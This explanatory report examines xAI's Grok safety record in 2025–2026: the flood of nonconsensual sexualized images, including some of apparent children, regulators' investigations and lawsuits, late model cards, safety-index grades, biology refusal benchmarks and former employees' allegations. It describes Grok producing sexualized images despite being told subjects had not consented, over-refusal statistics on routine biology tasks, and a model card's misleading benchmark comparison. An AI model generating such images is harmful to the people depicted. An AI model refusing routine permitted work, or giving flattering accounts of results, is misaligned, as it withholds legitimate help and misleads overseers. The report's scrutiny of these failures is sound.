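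xAI had also marketed Grok since 2023 as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other systems rejected, and in August 2025 it gave its image and video generator a "Spicy" mode. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of 2025. New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies that Grok was prone to producing such images.

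### How many images?

The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. X sued the group in 2023 over earlier research, but a court dismissed the case. The group examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X over eleven days from late December. About 65% were sexualized, which extrapolates to about 3 million of all the images posted. About 0.5% were sexualized images of people who appeared to be children, or about 23,000 when extrapolated the same way.

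The second figure rests on only about 100 images in the sample. If the sample was random, chance alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add further error. The figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, although Vergnolle writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center's category is also wider than the legal one. Its definition of sexualized images includes people in swimwear, and the count does not separate real people who had not consented from invented ones.

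Other counts are similar. The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images posted in nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women, according to OpenClassActions' *Class Action Filed Against xAI*. That is about 8,300 an hour. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 an hour over a single day in early January. The number of images showing children is less certain. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, looked at 20,000 images from the last week of December and judged that 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but it classed only 30 as sexualized images of the young or very young.

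These figures cover X alone. The standalone Grok app and website produced more explicit material, and nobody has a comparable estimate for them.

### What X and xAI restricted

On January 9, 2026, X limited image replies from Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Free users could still edit pictures through another button on X and the separate app. Virginia alleges that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". The restriction didn't change what the tool could do, but it linked each request to a payment record, which may deter some people.

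The measures X announced on January 14 came closer to addressing the cause. X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing on the platform, even for paying users, and that it would limit image creation and editing to paid accounts for accountability (Associated Press, 2026). On the same day, Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. His statement does not cover images that sexualize a child without nudity. By then, some news reports had quoted Grok's replies as admissions of lapses in its safeguards, but a model's reply to a user is not an admission by the company.

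Reuters journalists then tested the new limits on photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling Grok that the subjects had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. The samples are small, but a 67% compliance rate is far from a working safeguard, and the other models' refusals show that a developer could build one. In March, xAI restricted the image tool on its app and website to paying users, but in June Grok was still producing and hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women.

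### Investigations and lawsuits

| Authority | Action | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter, January | No public outcome apparent |
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Investigation of X since January 12 | Deciding whether X broke the law |
| European Commission | Investigation of X since January 26 | Undecided |
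| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Investigation of Grok's image tool | Found a breach of privacy law, June |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines | Blocked Grok, January | All lifted by February 1 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Lawsuits, November 23 | Allegations only |
| New Mexico | Lawsuit, December 1 | Allegations only |

Of these, Canada's is the clearest official finding against the company. The three Asian blocks lasted from five days to about three weeks, and each government lifted its block after X or xAI promised or introduced further safeguards.

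California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that xAI's practices violated the state's civil laws, a prosecutor's claim that a court would have to test (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties asked xAI how it would make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, remove the existing ones and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content (D.C. Attorney General, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). They acknowledged that the January limits seemed to have reduced the volume of these images.

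Ofcom has narrowed its inquiry into X. In October it said that X had fixed a problem that let some users reach pornography without verifying their age (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). It will now decide only on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints. The UK's data-protection regulator opened separate investigations of X and xAI in February.

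The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European case is about whether X did this properly before deploying Grok's functions in the EU. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one of them classes the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service from another company, but Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that the duty covers both. Vergnolle's position looks stronger, given how closely X has built Grok into its site.

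In the United States, both victims and states have sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over sexualized images of herself, and three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March. The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, arguing that the companies designed an unsafe product and misled the public about its safeguards. This approach may help them avoid a federal statute that shields websites from liability for what users post. Virginia calls X's January statements about the new limits false or misleading because users could still make the images through the Grok app and website.

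New Mexico's complaint, the newest, names Musk personally. *New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) lists five companies as defendants beside him, including SpaceX and X. Attorney General Raúl Torrez alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualized images of adults and children in the state, including real children living there, and that management ignored the warnings. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the 83-page complaint's claim that Grok "created and provided" the material, which treats the company as its maker and not merely its host. The state also alleges that xAI trained Grok on photographs from X without notice or consent. It seeks an injunction, the companies' profits from the conduct, and $5,000 for each willful violation. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) found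 no answer from the defendants by December 3.

### The company's defense

xAI has admitted less about the images than about the text incidents. In answer to Virginia and Oregon it said that such content is "abhorrent", that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections. It says it suspends such users and reports them to the police. In July 2026 it sued one of them, alleging that he had used Grok to turn ordinary photographs into child abuse material, as Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reports.

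Users who request such images are to blame, and many have committed crimes, but xAI may also be responsible, because Grok made the pictures and its public account published many of them. xAI has a stronger defense on the text incidents. It gave specific causes, apologized for the Hitler posts, and published its prompts, which most developers do not do. Publishing them exposed the company to criticism, since critics have used the prompts against it ever since, and that is a reason to give it credit.

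Musk argues more broadly that other chatbots are politically biased and refuse too many requests, so a freer one is worth some embarrassment. There is evidence for the claim of bias. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on most of the questions. They rated OpenAI's models furthest left on average, but xAI's came second.

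Musk then tried to shift Grok's politics. In an analysis published in September 2025, The New York Times put 41 questions from a political survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, chiefly on government and the economy, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Prompt edits can evidently shift a model's politics, but not very precisely.

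The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested how six leading models responded to antisemitic and extremist claims in more than 25,000 conversations between August and October 2025. In the results, published in January 2026, Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21. The scores depend on the League's own definitions, which include some disputed judgments about criticism of Zionism, and they measure how well a model rebuts such claims rather than how often it volunteers them. Still, the gap is probably too large for those definitions to explain all of it, and the tests began a month after xAI had removed the instructions it blamed for MechaHitler.

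## What do outside assessors and former staff say about xAI's safety work?

Outside judgments of xAI's safety work are mostly harsh. Most concern what the company publishes and when, because few outsiders have tested Grok for severe dangers and even fewer have seen how xAI makes decisions. Since July 2026, xAI has responded to some of the criticism with longer model cards and has done well in one outside test, but it still doesn't reliably publish a card on the day it releases a model.

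### Late model cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote eight days later that the company had not answered questions about whether a card existed. In Seoul the year before, xAI had promised to disclose what its models could do, which uses were inappropriate and how it had assessed their risks. The pledge set no deadline for each model, so the missing card was a clearer break with industry custom than with the pledge.

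Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether the results called for more safeguards. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of the matter "completely irresponsible". Nolan points out that OpenAI and Google had also released models before their cards. Both critics worked for xAI's competitors, but anyone could confirm that xAI had not published a card.

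Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The model card, published on August 20, supports his statement that xAI had done such tests. Because it came out six weeks after Grok 4's release, outsiders could not question the model's virology score or its rate of lying before the public began using it.

Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, makes a similar complaint, that Grok 4.5 launched with no model card and no safety results of any kind. This is half right. The model had no card when users of Cursor's programming tools got access on July 8, 2026, but SpaceXAI dated its first card July 14, so the gap had shrunk from six weeks to six days.

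Even a six-day delay may matter legally. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If Grok 4.5 is above that threshold and xAI had not published the summaries elsewhere, the company missed the deadline.

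With Grok 4.7, xAI seems to have gone back to releasing a model without a card. At the launch on September 21, it announced record results on two safety tests, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). The tests were a biology test from LatchBio, an outside company, and xAI's own HackerBench. xAI also credited the model's performance to a new base model, meaning that it had redone the first and largest phase of training. That makes it harder to argue that the card for Grok 4.6 also covers Grok 4.7.

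### The AI Safety Index

The best-known rating of AI companies' safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter that Musk signed in 2023. For the institute's newest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The panel included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

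| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 |

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and from a D to an F. Only DeepSeek's score fell further, and only slightly. The obvious explanation is the flood of sexualized images around the new year, and reviewers did cite it. But the grades by area, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also gives, suggest that it was not the main one.

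| Area | Main evidence | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Published tests, outside testing | D | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | Published rules | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | Published plans and research | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, treatment of whistleblowers | D | F |
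| Information sharing | Published prompts, pledges, policy positions | C | D |

xAI already had an F for current harms, so the images could not lower that grade, although they may have lowered the number behind it. Its grade fell in four other areas, by a full letter in governance and in information sharing but only slightly in risk assessment and safety frameworks. xAI also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, which left the panel with little but public documents.

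Of the six areas, only current harms is graded mainly on how models behave. Grades in the other five depend mostly on what companies publish or tell the Future of Life Institute. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies report. A company that did excellent safety work in secret would get a bad grade. That is reasonable, since outsiders couldn't rely on secret work, but an F in governance doesn't prove that a company does nothing internally.

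The institute also scores companies partly on whether they support a policy it campaigns for. One of its ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute is unlikely to be biased against Musk in particular, though, because he gave it $10 million in 2015.

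One reviewer on the panel found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether Grok could speed up AI research. The card under review named no outside experts who had tested the model before release. OpenAI, by comparison, gave several outside groups early access to GPT-5.5, including the British government's AI Security Institute. xAI pays outsiders up to $20,000 for finding conventional security flaws, but the program doesn't cover problems with how its models behave, such as prompts that get past Grok's refusals.

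The panel also wrote that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, which slightly overstated the problem. The framework then in force made release conditional on two thresholds, with an exception if the benefits outweighed the risk. But the panel found no defined decision-making authority and no body to audit the choice, so the company could grant itself the exception. The institute assessed this area using indicators developed by SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' frameworks, and even the best grade, Anthropic's, was a B-. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the larger companies had also been weakening their commitments.

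The evidence behind the index is now old. The institute stopped collecting it on June 3, 2026, and assessed xAI's testing from the card for Grok 4.1, released in November 2025. The panel therefore did not see the June 30 framework, from which xAI removed the thresholds and which would probably have lowered the company's grade. It also did not see the longer cards that began with Grok 4.5, which would probably have raised the grade.

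### What the longer cards added

The Grok 4.5 card partly fills the gap in AI research. SpaceXAI gave the model 29 tasks that its own engineers face, such as debugging the systems that train models and finding cases where a model in training has learned to cheat. This is the right kind of test for a serious worry, that AI systems could speed up their own development beyond what people can supervise. But xAI presents the results as a selling point, under the heading "R&D Enablement", and sets no level of ability at which it would add safeguards.

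The whole card is openly meant to help sell the model. xAI says its main purpose is to describe the model's strengths and limitations "to inform where this model is most useful", and the tests of coding and office work come first. The first version also contained a misleading comparison on CyberGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It put Grok 4.5 first with 80.4% and gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0% because Opus had refused the tasks. xAI said it was measuring ability, which a refusal does not show. Six days later, SpaceXAI revised the card, raising Opus's score to 78.1% and adding Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had both beaten Grok.

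Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index focuses even more narrowly on disclosure. For the December 2025 edition, researchers scored companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they reveal. xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14 points. The average was 40, and IBM came first with 95. The Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which covers Grok 3, gives xAI no points on the 20 questions about training data. On the six about computing and energy, xAI earned one point, for revealing that it trains on its own machines. It earned none for stating that Grok 3 used ten times the computing of earlier leading models, because it gave no specific amount.

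A developer with a dangerous model could get a perfect score on this index. Still, knowing what went into a model helps outsiders work out why it misbehaves, which would have been useful after the Hitler posts. xAI has since published a summary of Grok 4.5's training content for European regulators, so it would presumably score somewhat higher today.

### Tests by outsiders

The most favorable outside evidence comes from LatchBio, a company that makes data software for biologists. Its paper *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes a test of whether AI agents can tell ordinary biology from disguised attempts to do harm. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks, based on published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks that look like research but conceal a hazard, for example in a mislabeled data file. A good agent does the routine tasks and refuses the red-team ones.

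In LatchBio's tests, nearly every setup refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones, because the routine tasks contained more alarming words, such as "pathogen", that triggered the filters around the models. The version of Grok tested at that point refused about 13% of the red-team tasks when asked directly to do them.

Grok 4.6 performed much better. According to xAI, it refused 59.2% of the red-team tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning, not from filters. For instance, Grok detected when a harmless cover story did not match the attached file, and it identified viral genomes that the testers had cut into fragments.

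Grok 4.6 was the best model tested, but it beat chance by only 9 points on one measure and 15 on the other. An agent that refused half the tasks at random would score about 50% on both. Most of Grok's competitors did worse than chance at telling the two kinds of task apart. Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about 41% of the hidden hazards, equivalent to 19 of the 46.

A second biology test also favors xAI. *RefusalBench* compares models by Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A perfect model scores 1, and one that refuses at random scores about 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. On LatchBio's test, the same calculation gives Grok 4.6 about 0.24, if every routine task it left undone was a refusal. The scores most likely differ because LatchBio's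 testers deliberately hid the danger in their requests.

LatchBio tested the version of Grok 4.6 that xAI was serving at the time and described it as a significant improvement on "earlier-tested versions of Grok 4.6", but gave no scores for those versions. xAI had evidently changed the model's behavior while keeping its name. xAI's own statement, published on September 1, the same day as LatchBio's analysis, compares the results with Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.3 but doesn't mention an earlier Grok 4.6.

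The change was an improvement, and developers often update models already in use. But model cards and outside tests each describe a particular version. If a developer can change the version without renaming it, readers can't know whether the card or the test still applies, and a change for the worse would be just as hard to see. LatchBio had also put its benchmark's results and examples of agents' work online before this test, so xAI could have trained Grok to do well on similar tasks. There is no evidence that it did, and the way to find out would be to test Grok on new tasks.

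xAI justifies its concern about needless refusals by saying that health workers and researchers who can't get help may detect an outbreak later. LatchBio's data support the complaint, at least about crude filters. In one setup, a filter blocked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 40% of the routine tasks before the model could consider them. But by xAI's own standard, Grok 4.6 has work to do here too, since it left about a third of the routine tasks undone.

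There has been little outside testing of Grok for other severe risks. In mid-2025, METR estimated that Grok 4 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 1 hour and 50 minutes. This measures the model's ability, which matters for judging danger, but not whether it behaves safely. In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to give the American government early access to their models. Neither the American nor the British government's testing institute appears to have published an evaluation of Grok.

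### Accounts from inside

Former employees say xAI has few people working on safety and gives them little support. The Washington Post reported, based on internal documents, that the company of more than 1,200 people had two or three on its team for preventing major harms. The documents are stronger evidence than an anonymous recollection, but the figure may leave out people on other teams who train Grok to refuse requests or build its filters.

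CNN reported in January 2026, during the image scandal, that three people who had worked on safety at xAI had recently left, including the head of product safety. None gave a public reason. A month later The Verge quoted two unnamed former employees. One called safety "a dead org" at xAI, and the other said that Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. Their accounts fit Grok's marketing and output, but because they are anonymous, readers can't judge what they were in a position to know.

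The Future of Life Institute's panel similarly concluded that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". Its conclusion adds only limited evidence, because the panel worked mainly from public sources and xAI had not answered its survey. The 2026 model cards show that someone at xAI now runs dozens of safety tests, but not how many people do this or whether they can delay a release.

The most detailed allegations come from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leadership position. Kim sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned share offering. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), the complaint alleges that Kim repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, in ways ranging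 from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected proposals for safety measures and fired Kim in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety.

Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge and seeks unspecified damages. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, and no ruling or settlement appears to be public, so the allegations rest on Kim's word for now. Kim stands to gain from winning, and filing the suit just before a record share offering puts unusual pressure on the companies. But Kim also has a professional reputation to lose. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced Kim as its president the week before the suit.

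Kim says Musk expected xAI to test its models properly and Ba ignored him, but the former employees in The Verge say Musk himself was pushing against safety. Both accounts could be true if Musk wants tests for weapons and loss of control but regards limits on offensive or sexual output as censorship, which would also fit much of what he has said in public. If the case goes to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, messages between Kim, Ba and Musk could show what Musk asked for and why Kim lost the job.
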